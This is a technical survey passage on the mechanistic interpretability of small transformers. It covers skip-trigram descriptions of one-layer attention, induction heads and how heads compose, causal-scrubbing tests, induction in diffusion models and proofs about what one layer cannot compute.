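Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, used this kind of competition to challenge Elhage and colleagues' description of one-layer attention-only models as an ensemble of bigrams and skip-trigrams that one can read from the weights. He argued that such models can compute functions that no sum of bigrams and skip-trigrams can. In his example, the only possible strings are ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The token after Q is T if the string began with AC or BD, and F otherwise. This is the exclusive-or function, which depends on whether two inputs match and not on either alone.

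A sum of skip-trigrams gives each earlier token a fixed number of points towards T or away from it. Let a, b, c and d be the points for the four letters, and let q be the points that Q adds through the bigram table. A correct model needs

q + a + c > 0 and q + b + d > 0, but q + a + d < 0 and q + b + c < 0.

Adding the first two conditions gives 2q + a + b + c + d > 0, and adding the last two gives 2q + a + b + c + d < 0, so no choice of points satisfies them all. If the four strings are equally common, the lowest loss such a model can reach is 0.69 nats, which it gets by giving T and F equal probability.

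Two attention heads solve the task. The table below gives each head's attention scores from Q and what the head writes if it attends to a token:

| Token | Score, head 1 | Head 1 writes | Score, head 2 | Head 2 writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | nothing | +10 | nothing |
| B | +10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |

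In a string that begins with B, head 1 puts nearly all its attention on B and writes nothing. Head 2 attends to the second letter instead, and writes F if that letter is C and T if it is D. If the string begins with A, head 2 attends to A and writes nothing, while head 1 attends to the second letter. Each head has a skip-trigram from C, with head 1 predicting T and head 2 predicting F, and the first letter determines which of them has an effect.

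A longer pattern, "A … C … Q T", would cover this case. But softmax divides each score by a total over all tokens so far, so any number of tokens can interact. Shlegeris argued that for any fixed pattern length, a one-layer model with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can compute something that a sum of patterns of that length can't. Elhage and colleagues had noted that the attention pattern depends on every earlier token but hadn't pursued the point.

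Adhikari tested whether training produces anything similar. The task was a simplified version of completing "When John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Each sequence had two different names, then one of them again, and the model had to predict the name that appeared only once. With six names, there were 60 possible sequences. A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%, because it copied both equally. A one-layer model with two heads reached perfect accuracy.

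One head in the successful model, with an OV score of 1, attended to the first two names and copied both. The other head, with an OV score of 0.55, mostly added the right name minus the wrong one, which cancelled the wrong name when the two heads' outputs were summed.

Adhikari's claim that skip-grams can't solve this task holds only if the patterns ignore position. Suppose each of the first two names adds 1 to its own logit, and the third subtracts 2 from its own. The name that occurs once ends at 1, the repeated name at −1 and every absent name at 0. The trained model didn't use this scheme. On average, its second head attended more to whichever of the first two names wasn't repeated. In a single layer, a token's attention score can't depend on the other earlier tokens, so only competition for attention can produce that difference. So training can find solutions based on competition even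 when a sum of position-specific patterns would be enough.

### Can the tables be read without the data?

Chris Olah, one of Elhage's co-authors, accepted the example but described it as competition between skip-trigrams. He compared the QK table to a list of how strongly proteins bind to a target. A protein that binds more strongly can block one that binds more weakly, but each still has its own binding strength. Likewise, each entry of the QK table is a real property of the head, but its effect depends on which other tokens are present.

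Shlegeris and Olah agree on the mathematics but disagree about what it takes to understand a weight. Shlegeris holds that a weight is understandable only if one can tell what it does without looking at the other weights or the training data. He imagined a head that suggests related nouns in news articles. In computer code, the head might attend strongly to Python keywords and write nothing, which would suppress its news patterns. Someone reading its largest skip-trigrams would miss this effect, because the tables don't show which tokens tend to occur together. Olah prefers an account that covers all inputs, partly because one tied to familiar text may fail on unusual prompts.

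It is unclear how much this matters for ordinary text. Shlegeris reported, without giving figures, that in informal tests bigrams and skip-trigrams were a fair but not excellent description of real one-layer language models. A commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* argued that skip-trigrams may be the wrong units for describing such models.

Some researchers still work out what attention heads do from their weights alone. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) treats a head's OV matrix as a table that maps tokens to tokens, much as Elhage and colleagues did, but in full language models. It also mentions a variant that first passes the embeddings through the model's first feed-forward layer, which makes sense because that layer changes the token vectors so much.

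Olah's later work gives the data a larger role. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied interference weights, which exist only because a model squeezes many features into few dimensions. The unwanted link from "IN" to "utions" in the one-layer model described earlier is an example. They compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and trained the model twice from different random starts. Only the useful weights agreed between the two runs. In a more realistic version, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so keeping only the largest weights would not separate them. The most direct test is to remove each weight and measure the loss, but this takes too much computation in large models. Most of the alternatives they proposed, such as measuring how often a weight has an effect, also need data. They suggest that interference may be the main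 obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour across all inputs.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also uses data to compare heads. It weights each direction a head reads or writes by how much real activations vary along it, because similarity between two heads matters little in directions where activations don't vary.

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) connects weights and data more directly by predicting a model's weights from statistics of the training text, including which tokens follow each other and which are interchangeable. In a three-layer attention-based model trained on simple stories, the learned weights still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the predictions after 30 passes through the data. This helps explain the weights' values, but an entry's effect on a given prompt can still depend on tokens that the entry doesn't involve.

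### Extracting rules from GPT-2 small

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, took both competition and data into account in a larger model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads with feed-forward layers in between. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of each head, and used an existing autoencoder with 24,576 features for the head's input. They then looked for the input features that make each output feature active.

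For an output feature u, each input feature k has a value score, which measures how much k activates u if the head attends to it. Each pair of features also has an attention score, which measures how strongly a current token with feature q attends to a token with feature k. These scores play the roles of the OV and QK tables, with features in place of tokens. Friedman and colleagues describe three kinds of rule:

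- **Skip-gram rules** activate u when k occurred earlier and q is present now. One first-layer feature responds to "then" after an earlier "If".
- **Absence rules** suppress u when a distractor is present. Another first-layer feature responds to "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address. If "twitter" also occurs, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature.
- **Counting rules** depend on how often something occurs. A third first-layer feature tends to respond more strongly when "games" appears several times.

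Competition between tokens for attention also lets a head count mentions of a word. Suppose a head has a default token whose softmax weight, before normalisation, equals that of four mentions of "games". One mention then receives a fifth of the attention, two together receive a third and four together receive half. An output feature with a threshold of 0.3 would respond to two mentions but not to one.

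The input autoencoder allows about 600 million pairs of features. To narrow them down, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 input features with the highest value scores for each output feature, and for each of these the 100 current-token features with the highest attention scores. They then ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs, either by multiplying the two scores or by using gradients to estimate how much each pair contributed on a small set of training examples. With fewer pairs, the gradient method found more of the cases where a feature was active, but it also produced more false positives.

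To test the skip-gram rules, Friedman and colleagues randomly sampled 100 features from each head, excluding rarely active ones. For each feature, they collected the 100 text passages that activated it most and 100 random passages where it was inactive, and kept half for evaluation. (The paper's appendix gives 150 of each and a three-way split.) A set of rules predicted that the feature was active if any of its pairs matched. The researchers measured precision, the share of these predictions that were right, and recall, the share of active cases that the rules found.

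They report that, for most features, up to about 100 skip-gram rules for each feature describe it well. The test is fairly easy. It leaves out weak activations, and random passages rarely resemble the ones that activate a feature, so a rule that is too broad makes few visible mistakes. The score also ignores how strongly a feature responds.

Fits were generally worse in later layers, which also needed more pairs. In the first layer, an input feature corresponds to particular tokens, so a rule such as "If … then" is easy to state. Inputs to later layers also contain the results of earlier heads and feed-forward layers. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the features from the existing autoencoder may also be poor units for describing attention.

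The paper gives three figures for absence rules, which count different things. According to the abstract, over a fourth of first-layer features have them. According to a sentence about the first layer in the introduction, over a third of skip-gram features have at least one distractor. In the results section, a majority of skip-gram features have one, and the share rises in later layers. Friedman and colleagues made these counts from the weights. For each output feature, they took one high-scoring pair and looked for another input feature with a higher attention score and a negative value score.

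A distractor in the weights may rarely occur in real text. Among passages that contained a skip-gram pattern, only 5% to 25% also contained its distractor. When a distractor did occur, the output feature was less active on average. To check that the distractor was the cause, Friedman and colleagues added a word that triggers it to the start of passages. They tested only first-layer features, and activation fell further as they added more copies of the word. Their count can miss distractors because it requires a negative value score. In Shlegeris's example, B writes nothing but still blocks C and D by taking their attention.

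Friedman and colleagues studied one head at a time, but many features may not belong to a single head. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a sparse model with 100,000 features to reproduce the attention of an 18-layer transformer, and let each feature use any mixture of heads within a layer. When they restricted each feature to one head, the sparse model usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The features ranged continuously from narrow ones that act like skip-trigrams to broad ones that copy large amounts of information, though the researchers had expected a divide between the two. Their method takes the attention patterns from the original model as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attends where it does, which they regard as the main problem still to solve.

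## Two attention layers: continuing a pattern seen earlier in the text

In a model with one attention layer, where a head attends depends only on the tokens and their positions. In a model with two, the first layer's heads add their outputs to the residual stream before the second layer reads it, so second-layer heads can use those outputs. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. Without it, a second layer would only add more heads for skip-trigrams. Their small two-layer models used composition mainly for induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it.

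### Query, key and value composition

A head reads the residual stream, including the output of earlier heads, through its query, key and value matrices. For example, if a first-layer head has copied "Barack" into the position of "Obama", a second-layer head can read that copy through any of the three.

- In query composition, a later head working at "Obama" reads the copied "Barack" into its query. It can then look for text about Barack Obama in particular.
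- In key composition, a later head working elsewhere reads the copied "Barack" in the key at "Obama". It can then search for a word that came after "Barack".
- In value composition, a later head that attends to "Obama" for any reason picks up the copied "Barack" and carries it along.

Query and key composition change where the later head looks. Value composition changes only what it moves.

Value composition is the simplest to write down, because two successive moves of information amount to a single move. If head h₁ acts first and h₂ second, the pair behaves like one head with attention pattern A^h₂ A^h₁ and OV circuit W_OV^h₂ W_OV^h₁. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. For example, if two heads each put 0.9 of their attention on the previous token, their virtual head puts at least 0.81 on the token two back.

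Virtual heads appear as extra terms when the two-layer model is multiplied out into paths:

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E) + Σ_h₁,h₂ (A^h₂ A^h₁) ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h₂ W_OV^h₁ W_E).

The first sum covers the heads of both layers, and the second covers every pair of one first-layer head and one second-layer head. With 12 heads per layer, there is one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through a virtual head. Query and key composition affect the attention patterns of the second-layer heads, so they add no terms to this expression.

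The number of possible virtual heads grows quickly with depth. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 ordinary heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues speculated that virtual heads matter more in large models. An ordinary head, with its own attention pattern and 64 or more dimensions, is unwieldy for a small job such as carrying the tense of an earlier verb.

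### Measuring composition from the weights

To find out which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues compared what the first head can write with what the second can read. Let R be the matrix through which the second head reads: W_QKᵀ for query composition, W_QK for key composition and W_OV for value composition. The composition score is

‖R W_OV^h₁‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W_OV^h₁‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the second head reads only directions that the first never writes to, the product is zero and so is the score. Matrices with random orientations overlap a little by chance and score about 1/√d, or 0.036 in a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues subtracted this kind of baseline, and found that most pairs of heads scored well below it.

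The score can miss real connections. Suppose two heads each use 64 directions equally strongly and share exactly one of them. Their score is 1/64, or 0.016, which is less than half the random baseline, even if the model relies on that one direction. Larger models seem to have such narrow channels. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) examined pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier experiments had shown to interact, and found that their scores were not reliably higher than those of random pairs. They then used singular value decomposition to split each matrix into separate directions. In one pair, one of the 64 directions scored five standard deviations above the average. This method worked for query and value composition but not for key composition, which induction mainly uses.

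*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) instead measures the angles between the subspaces that two heads use. On a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name, this measure distinguished the known connections between heads more clearly than the composition score did.

### Induction on four tokens

The induction circuit needs two heads. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each token into the position after it. An induction head in the second layer then uses that information to find the place where the current token occurred before. Suppose the text is "7 3 9 7", and the model has to predict what comes next:

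| Position | Token | Previous-token head writes | Score from the final "7" | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | nothing | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 3 | "preceded by 7" | 8 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 9 | "preceded by 3" | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 7 | "preceded by 9" | 0 | 0.0003 |

At position 2, the residual stream now holds both the token "3" and the note "preceded by 7", in different subspaces. At position 4, the induction head forms a query from the current token, "7". Its key matrix reads the notes, so the query matches the note at position 2, with a score of 8. Softmax gives that position e⁸/(e⁸ + 3), or about 0.999, of the attention.

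The head's value matrix reads the token instead of the note, so it picks up "3". If the OV circuit adds 5 to the logit of whichever token the head attends to, the logit of "3" rises by almost exactly 5. In a vocabulary of ten digits with otherwise equal logits, this raises the probability of "3" from 0.10 to 0.94.

A longer text dilutes the attention. Among 2,048 positions, the context length of Elhage and colleagues' models, a position with a score of 8 would get only 0.59 of the attention if all the others scored 0, and a position with a score of 12 would get 0.99. When the current token hasn't occurred before, the trained heads attend to a default token at the start of the text.

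The circuit works with any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. A skip-trigram instead needs its own table entries for every combination it covers. With only one layer, the final "7" could attend to the earlier "7" but not to the token after it, because no earlier head would have marked that token as following a "7".

### The matching term

Elhage and colleagues also multiply out the attention scores of a second-layer head into paths, writing each term as A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W. A_q describes how a first-layer head moved information into the query's position, A_k describes the same for the key's position, and W is a table that scores pairs of tokens. A_q or A_k is the identity if its information came straight from the embedding. With 12 first-layer heads plus the embedding, each side has 13 possible sources, which gives 169 terms.

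The induction circuit depends on one of them:

Id ⊗ A^prev ⊗ W, where W = W_Eᵀ W_QK^ind W_OV^prev W_E.

The query comes directly from the current token, and the key comes from the token before the attended position. The table W compares the two. In the digit example, W is a 10-by-10 matrix with 8 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so the score is 8 when the two tokens match and 0 otherwise.

### Evidence from the two-layer model

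Elhage and colleagues identified these heads by their high key-composition scores. They examined the heads' attention patterns on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, where the heads helped predict the later pieces of names such as "Dursley". But "ley" is likely to follow "Durs" anyway, so ordinary text isn't enough to establish what a head does. The researchers therefore sampled tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. The statistics of English don't help predict such text, but the heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one.

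This test shows what the heads do but not how, so Elhage and colleagues examined the weights. If the account is right, the matching table W and the head's OV table should both tend to map tokens to themselves, and so have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads were at the extreme positive end for both tables. The researchers had chosen these heads for their strong key composition, but that did not guarantee positive eigenvalues. A large matching table could just as well have had negative ones, in which case the head would have avoided matches.

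They also tested whether they could ignore virtual heads. A virtual head has no activation of its own to delete, so they ran the model several times:

1. They ran it normally and saved every attention pattern.
2. They ran it again with those patterns fixed, saved each head's output, and added zero to the residual stream in its place. The resulting loss reflects only the direct path.
3. They ran it once more with the same patterns, and added the outputs saved in step 2. Each head had computed these from the bare token embeddings, so the loss now reflects the direct path and single heads, without any value composition.

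The small remaining difference from the full model's loss is the contribution of the virtual heads. Among paths through a single head, those through the second layer mattered most. Since the attention patterns stayed fixed, the second-layer heads still benefited from query and key composition. The experiment therefore shows only that value composition added little in this model.

### The correction of 2023

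In Elhage and colleagues' original diagram of the two-layer model, the only significant composition was key composition between several induction heads and a single previous-token head. They published a correction in 2023 because their software had reordered the factors in a product of matrices to save computation. Reordering them this way is safe for eigenvalues, but it can change the norm. For example, if A keeps only the first coordinate of a two-dimensional vector and B moves the second coordinate into first place, then AB has a norm of 1, while BA is zero.

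The faulty calculation had accidentally measured how much an induction head builds its query from the same subspace that the previous-token head writes to. The induction circuit depends on this overlap, so the diagram showed that connection clearly and filtered out the others. In the corrected version, the connection to the previous-token head was as important as before, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the model was less simple than Elhage and colleagues had thought. The error affected no other diagram, so the results on random tokens, eigenvalues and virtual heads still stand.

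### How much the simple description leaves out

A head can have the right attention pattern and the right eigenvalues and still depend on information that the simple description omits. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a stricter test. Any account of a circuit implies that some activations don't matter for the behaviour. The experimenter replaces those activations with ones the model computes on an unrelated text and checks whether the behaviour persists.

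The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports such a test on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. By looking at attention patterns, the researchers identified one previous-token head and two induction heads. They evaluated the model on web text at positions where the current token was one after which induction tends to help more than bigrams do. The average loss there was 0.160 nats. When the two induction heads ran on an unrelated text while everything else ran normally, it rose to 0.213. The researchers scored each description by how much of this gap of 0.053 it recovered:

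recovered = (0.213 − loss under the description) / 0.053.

Under the simple description, the value and query inputs to the induction heads depend only on the token at their own position, and the key input depends only on what the previous-token head copied from one position back. Restricting the value alone to this information recovered 90% of the gap, restricting the key alone recovered 79%, and restricting the query alone recovered 51%. Applying all three restrictions at once recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

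The researchers then relaxed the description step by step. Each row of this table includes the changes in the rows above it:

| Description | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple description | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Include the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
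| Treat three first-layer heads as always attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Allow for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The second row reflects how first-layer heads change the tokens' own vectors. Many of these heads attend partly to the current position, which adds a transformed copy of the token to the residual stream. The induction heads learned to use that copy along with the original embedding, so removing it damages the match.

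Three first-layer heads needed separate treatment because they attend to every earlier copy of the current token. All copies have the same embedding, so such a head writes much the same thing as if it attended only to the current position. But its attention pattern varies from text to text, so a pattern taken from an unrelated text puts attention on the wrong tokens. The exceptions in the last row concern cases where the previous-token head doesn't attend one position back. In "I've", for instance, the tokenizer splits a curly apostrophe into two tokens, and from "ve" the head skips both and attends to "I".

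A resampled activation carries real information about the wrong text, so it can push the induction heads towards wrong predictions as well as remove useful information. The score can even be negative, so 35% doesn't mean that the simple description is right about 35% of the circuit. The researchers also asked some of the people who had proposed the simple description, in a paper on induction heads, to guess the result. Their guesses were roughly right, so they didn't regard the description as complete. The test does establish that these heads match on more than a single previous token and draw on most of the first layer.

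In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) repeated the exercise on a model with the same design. Given "I missed you so bad I missed you so", this model predicts "much" after the first "so" but "bad" after the second. They measured the size of the change in loss on each token, ignoring its sign, so that increases on some tokens couldn't cancel decreases on others. By this measure, the simple description explained 28.2% of what the induction heads did, and a version that matched on three tokens explained 55.2%.

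Much of the remainder came from a behaviour other than induction, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call parroting. One of the two heads also copied earlier words that tend to recur, such as names, regardless of the current token. This is essentially the copying that heads in one-layer models do. The head combines parroting and induction by adding their attention scores before the softmax. Including the paths that parroting needs raised the explained share to 73.5%.

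### A definition that doesn't depend on the mechanism

A definition by mechanism is hard to apply to larger models because a single head can combine several behaviours and read from several sources. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to the right token. On "7 3 9 7", the head in the worked example would score 0.999. Under this definition, an induction head may find the right token by any method, and it may also parrot or do something else on ordinary text.

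When a task requires only matching and copying, training does seem to produce the standard circuit. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, replaced tokens with random vectors. The last vector in each sequence is a noisy, transformed version of an earlier vector, and the model has to output a transformed version of the vector that came after that earlier one. Every sequence is new, so there are no pairs to memorise. They trained GPT-2 and Llama 3 architectures with 2 to 32 layers, and every model that solved the task had a previous-token head in an earlier layer than its induction head. They then froze the attention layers of one model and retrained only its input and output embeddings on images of handwritten characters. The model learned the new task quickly, which suggests that the circuit didn't depend on the kind of data the model was first trained on.

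### Matching on longer prefixes

A circuit that matches only the current token can't distinguish between several earlier occurrences. In "5 7 3 2 7 9 5 7", the current token, "7", appears twice earlier, followed first by "3" and then by "9". If both positions get a score of 8, each receives about half the attention. But only the first "7" follows a "5", as the current one does, so "3" is the better guess.

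Another term in the expansion of the attention scores can use this:

A^(−1) ⊗ A^(−2) ⊗ W.

This term compares the token one position before the current one with the token two positions before the attended one. If this match adds 4 to the score at "3", that position has a score of 12 against 8 and gets 98% of the attention. The term needs query composition as well as key composition, because the current position also has to contain information about the token before it. It also needs a first-layer head that attends further back than one token. Elhage and colleagues had seen such heads in other two-layer models, and the three-token window in the Redwood tests also suggests a head of this kind.

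GPT-2 small has several induction heads in the same layer that seem to do the same job. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that one of these heads, 5.1, specialises in long matching prefixes and another, 5.5, in short ones.

Kissane and colleagues also examined what induction heads output. In a two-layer model, they found hundreds of features that each represent the prediction, by induction, that a specific token comes next. The "board" feature, for example, is active at the second "black" in a text that has already contained "blackboard". In a million tokens of text, they found 68 places where this pattern occurred but the feature was inactive. They checked all 68 by hand and judged that "board" was not a sensible prediction in any of them, often because induction more strongly supported a different token.

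### Induction by position

Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, which adds a position vector to each token's embedding. In the standard circuit, the previous-token head leaves a note at every position in advance. In the position-based version, the first head works backwards from the current token. On "7 3 9 7", it would go as follows:

1. At position 4, a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous "7" and copies its position vector, so the residual stream now contains "position 1".
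2. The induction head reads this into its query and rotates it forward by one step, to "position 2".
3. The query matches the position vector at position 2, where the head finds "3" and copies it.

This is query composition, because the earlier head changes the induction head's queries, which determine what it looks for, but not its keys. Olsson and colleagues call it pointer arithmetic, after the programming technique of adding one to a memory address to reach the next item.

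The mechanism requires position vectors in the residual stream, where heads can copy them. Elhage and colleagues' models use position only when computing queries and keys. So do models with rotary embeddings, a popular method that rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Olsson and colleagues mention the mechanism only briefly and don't say how much of GPT-2's induction relies on it. Merullo and colleagues treat key composition with a previous-token head as an established part of GPT-2 small, so the model may use both methods.

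### Masked diffusion models: matching in both directions

Masked diffusion language models start from a sequence in which a mask token hides some or all of the words. They fill in the hidden words over several steps, using the visible text on both sides, rather than generating text from left to right. The standard induction circuit can't work at a masked position because its query has to come from the current token, and every mask has the same embedding.

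Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small attention-only diffusion models alongside ordinary left-to-right models with the same architecture and data. Each test sequence was 256 random tokens followed by an exact copy, with some tokens masked in one half. They scored induction as the increase in the log-probability of the right token compared with a sequence without repetition. Diffusion models with one layer scored near zero, while those with two layers scored 4.13 nats when the visible copy came before the mask and 4.07 when it came after, so the direction made almost no difference.

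The circuit has two branches. Suppose the text contains "7 3 9" in one place and "7", a mask and "9" in another. One first-layer head copies information from the left neighbour into each position, and another copies it from the right. The mask's position then holds the notes "preceded by 7" and "followed by 9", and so does the position of the visible "3". Second-layer heads match these notes and copy the "3". Some of them use mainly the left-hand notes and others the right-hand ones, which corresponds to the terms

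A^prev ⊗ A^prev ⊗ W and A^next ⊗ A^next ⊗ W.

In each induction head that Catruna and Radoi analysed, the term in which the same first-layer head supplies both query and key added 2.7 to 8.3 to the attention score for the right position. No other term added more than 2.4. In the two-layer models, the induction score was between 3.5 and 3.9 nats, and removing either of the two first-layer heads lowered it by about 2 nats.

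In other prompts, the branches disagreed. The left neighbour matched one place in the text and the right neighbour matched another, and the two places supplied different candidates for the token in between. The models gave the two candidates nearly equal probability. Removing the head that copies from the left shifted the prediction towards the candidate that matched on the right, and removing the other head did the opposite.

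The diffusion models' advantage over left-to-right models comes entirely from seeing both sides of the mask. The two-layer diffusion models scored 4.39 nats with both sides visible, but 2.23 when the researchers hid the four tokens to the right of the mask. The left-to-right models scored 3.46. These results come from random tokens in models with at most three layers and no feed-forward layers. For the weight analysis, the researchers used versions with layer normalisation removed. It is not yet known whether large diffusion models copy in the same way on ordinary text.

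Here too, the circuit with one neighbour on each side is a simplification. When only the tokens directly next to the mask matched the visible copy, the score was 2.28 nats. With two matching tokens on each side it was 4.29, and further matches added almost nothing. Weaker first-layer heads that attend two positions away supply the extra information, which makes the induction heads focus more sharply on the right position.

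## What extra layers make possible

The induction circuit uses two layers, but that doesn't rule out some other way of doing the same job in one. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer model would have to be very large. In their version of the task, the model must perform induction at every position, using the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, and output a special symbol if there was none. Suppose a one-layer transformer has h heads of dimension m and computes with p bits of precision. If it gets every text of n tokens right, then

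h · m · p ≥ c · n

for some constant c, so the product has to grow in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, one head per layer and a fixed dimension are enough. Only the precision has to grow, in proportion to log n.

### Too few bits through one layer

The proof turns the model into a way for two people to communicate. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob has a number between 1 and k. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit at his numbered position in her list. The message must contain at least k bits. If it were shorter, two different lists would share a message, so Bob would give the same answer for both at a position where they differ, and one answer would be wrong.

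Alice and Bob now write a text together, taking turns one token at a time. Alice writes her bits in order. Before each bit, Bob writes "?" if it is the one he wants and "0" otherwise. The text ends with another "?". If Alice's list is 0, 1, 1, 0 and Bob wants the third bit, the text is "0 0 0 1 ? 1 0 0 ?". Induction at the final "?" predicts the token that followed the earlier "?", which is Alice's third bit. A model that performs induction therefore outputs the bit Bob wants.

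If the model has only one layer, Alice can help Bob compute its answer with a short message. The final query comes from "?", which both of them know, and the keys and values at Alice's positions depend only on her bits. She can therefore compute her part of each head's weighted average and send it to Bob, along with the total softmax weight on her positions. Bob then adds his own tokens' share. The message contains m + 1 numbers per head, each a few times p bits long, no matter how long Alice's list is. But it needs at least k bits, and k is about half of n, so h · m · p has to grow with n.

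The argument fails for two layers. After the first layer, the vector at each of Alice's positions can include information about Bob's token just before it, for example through a previous-token head. Alice doesn't know Bob's tokens, so she can no longer compute her part alone.

### What the one-layer theorem leaves open

The theorem allows a one-layer model to use any function for turning the final vector into a prediction, so adding a feed-forward layer after the attention layer wouldn't help. But the theorem is otherwise weak. Suppose a model has 12 heads of 64 dimensions, like most of Elhage and colleagues' models, and a precision of p = 16 bits. If each number in Alice's message takes 3p bits, the whole message has about 37,000 bits. The proof then excludes induction only for texts longer than about 75,000 tokens, while Elhage and colleagues' models read 2,048. The theorem therefore doesn't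 explain why small one-layer models lack induction heads, although Sanford and colleagues cite experiments in which one-layer models were hard to train on the task and two-layer models learned it.

The theorem also concerns models that are right about every text, including texts built to be difficult. Knowing which tokens usually go together helps with ordinary text, but not with Alice's bits, which are arbitrary. One-layer models already store pairs such as " Ralph" and "alph". A larger one-layer model can store more, so it can imitate induction for common tokens without being able to do it for all tokens.

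Precision must count as part of a model's size here. Kozachinskiy (2024) explains in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* that with unlimited precision, one attention layer can pack the whole text into the digits of a number. A large enough feed-forward layer can then compute anything from that number.

### Several hops in a few layers

Induction can be chained. In the text "4 5 3 4 2 3 1 2 1", the final "1" occurred earlier, followed by "2". That "2" also occurred earlier, followed by "3", and repeating the step gives "4" and then "5". In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) call this k-hop induction, where k is the number of steps. One hop gives "2", and four hops give "5".

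Four hops might seem to need four induction heads in a row, plus a layer for the previous-token head. But every position can work out its own hops at the same time as the others, and later layers can combine the results. The first layer copies each token into the position after it, as in ordinary induction. In the second, each position finds where one hop leads and stores that position number as a pointer. In every later layer, each position goes where its pointer leads and copies the pointer it finds there, which doubles the number of hops:

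| Position | Token | Pointer after layer 2 (1 hop) | After layer 3 (2 hops) | After layer 4 (4 hops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 | none |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | none |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | none | none |

After layer 3, position 9 points to position 6, which points to position 2. In layer 4, position 9 copies position 6's pointer and finds "5". When k is a power of two, following k hops takes log₂ k + 2 layers with one head each, so 16 hops need only six layers, and the dimension doesn't grow with the length of the text.

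The shortcut depends on processing all positions in parallel. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and carries a memory of limited size. Sanford and colleagues proved that such a network needs either at least k layers or a memory that grows in proportion to n/k⁶. Similarly, a one-layer transformer that writes out intermediate tokens before answering must write at least k of them or be similarly large.

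To test whether transformers learn the shortcut in training, Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on texts of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet. They trained each model on tasks of 0 to 16 hops, with the number of hops given in the input. Four-layer models did well up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8 and six-layer models up to 16, as expected if each extra layer doubles the number of hops a model can handle. The researchers also found heads that attended to positions one or more hops away, much as in the construction, though attention patterns alone can't show that the trained models work the same way.

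### Which limits are proved

The doubling scheme shows that about log k layers are enough for k-hop induction. The claim that a transformer of modest width needs roughly that many rests on a conjecture about networks of computers that each hold a small part of a graph and exchange messages in rounds. Under the conjecture, the number of rounds needed to distinguish one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2 grows with log N. Sanford and colleagues showed that such computers can simulate a transformer with a fixed number of rounds per layer. They also encoded the ring problem as a text in which k hops lead along the ring and return to the start only if there are two rings. A transformer that solved k-hop induction with far fewer than log k layers would therefore refute the conjecture, provided that its number of heads times its dimension grew more slowly than k.

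*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) proves, without relying on a conjecture, that a single layer with k heads and no feed-forward layer can't tell whether the number of 1s among k + 1 bits is odd, whatever its dimension or precision. With k + 1 heads, it can. Exclusive-or is the case of two bits, so Shlegeris's two-head solution uses the fewest heads possible. With one head, multiplying the logit difference between the two answers by the softmax total leaves a sum of terms that each depend on one token, and no such sum computes exclusive-or. With k heads, multiplying by all k totals leaves products of k terms, and no product can involve all k + 1 bits. The same argument shows that k heads in one layer can't follow k + 1 hops. For ordinary induction, it shows only that at least one head is needed, which adds nothing to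 the earlier theorem.

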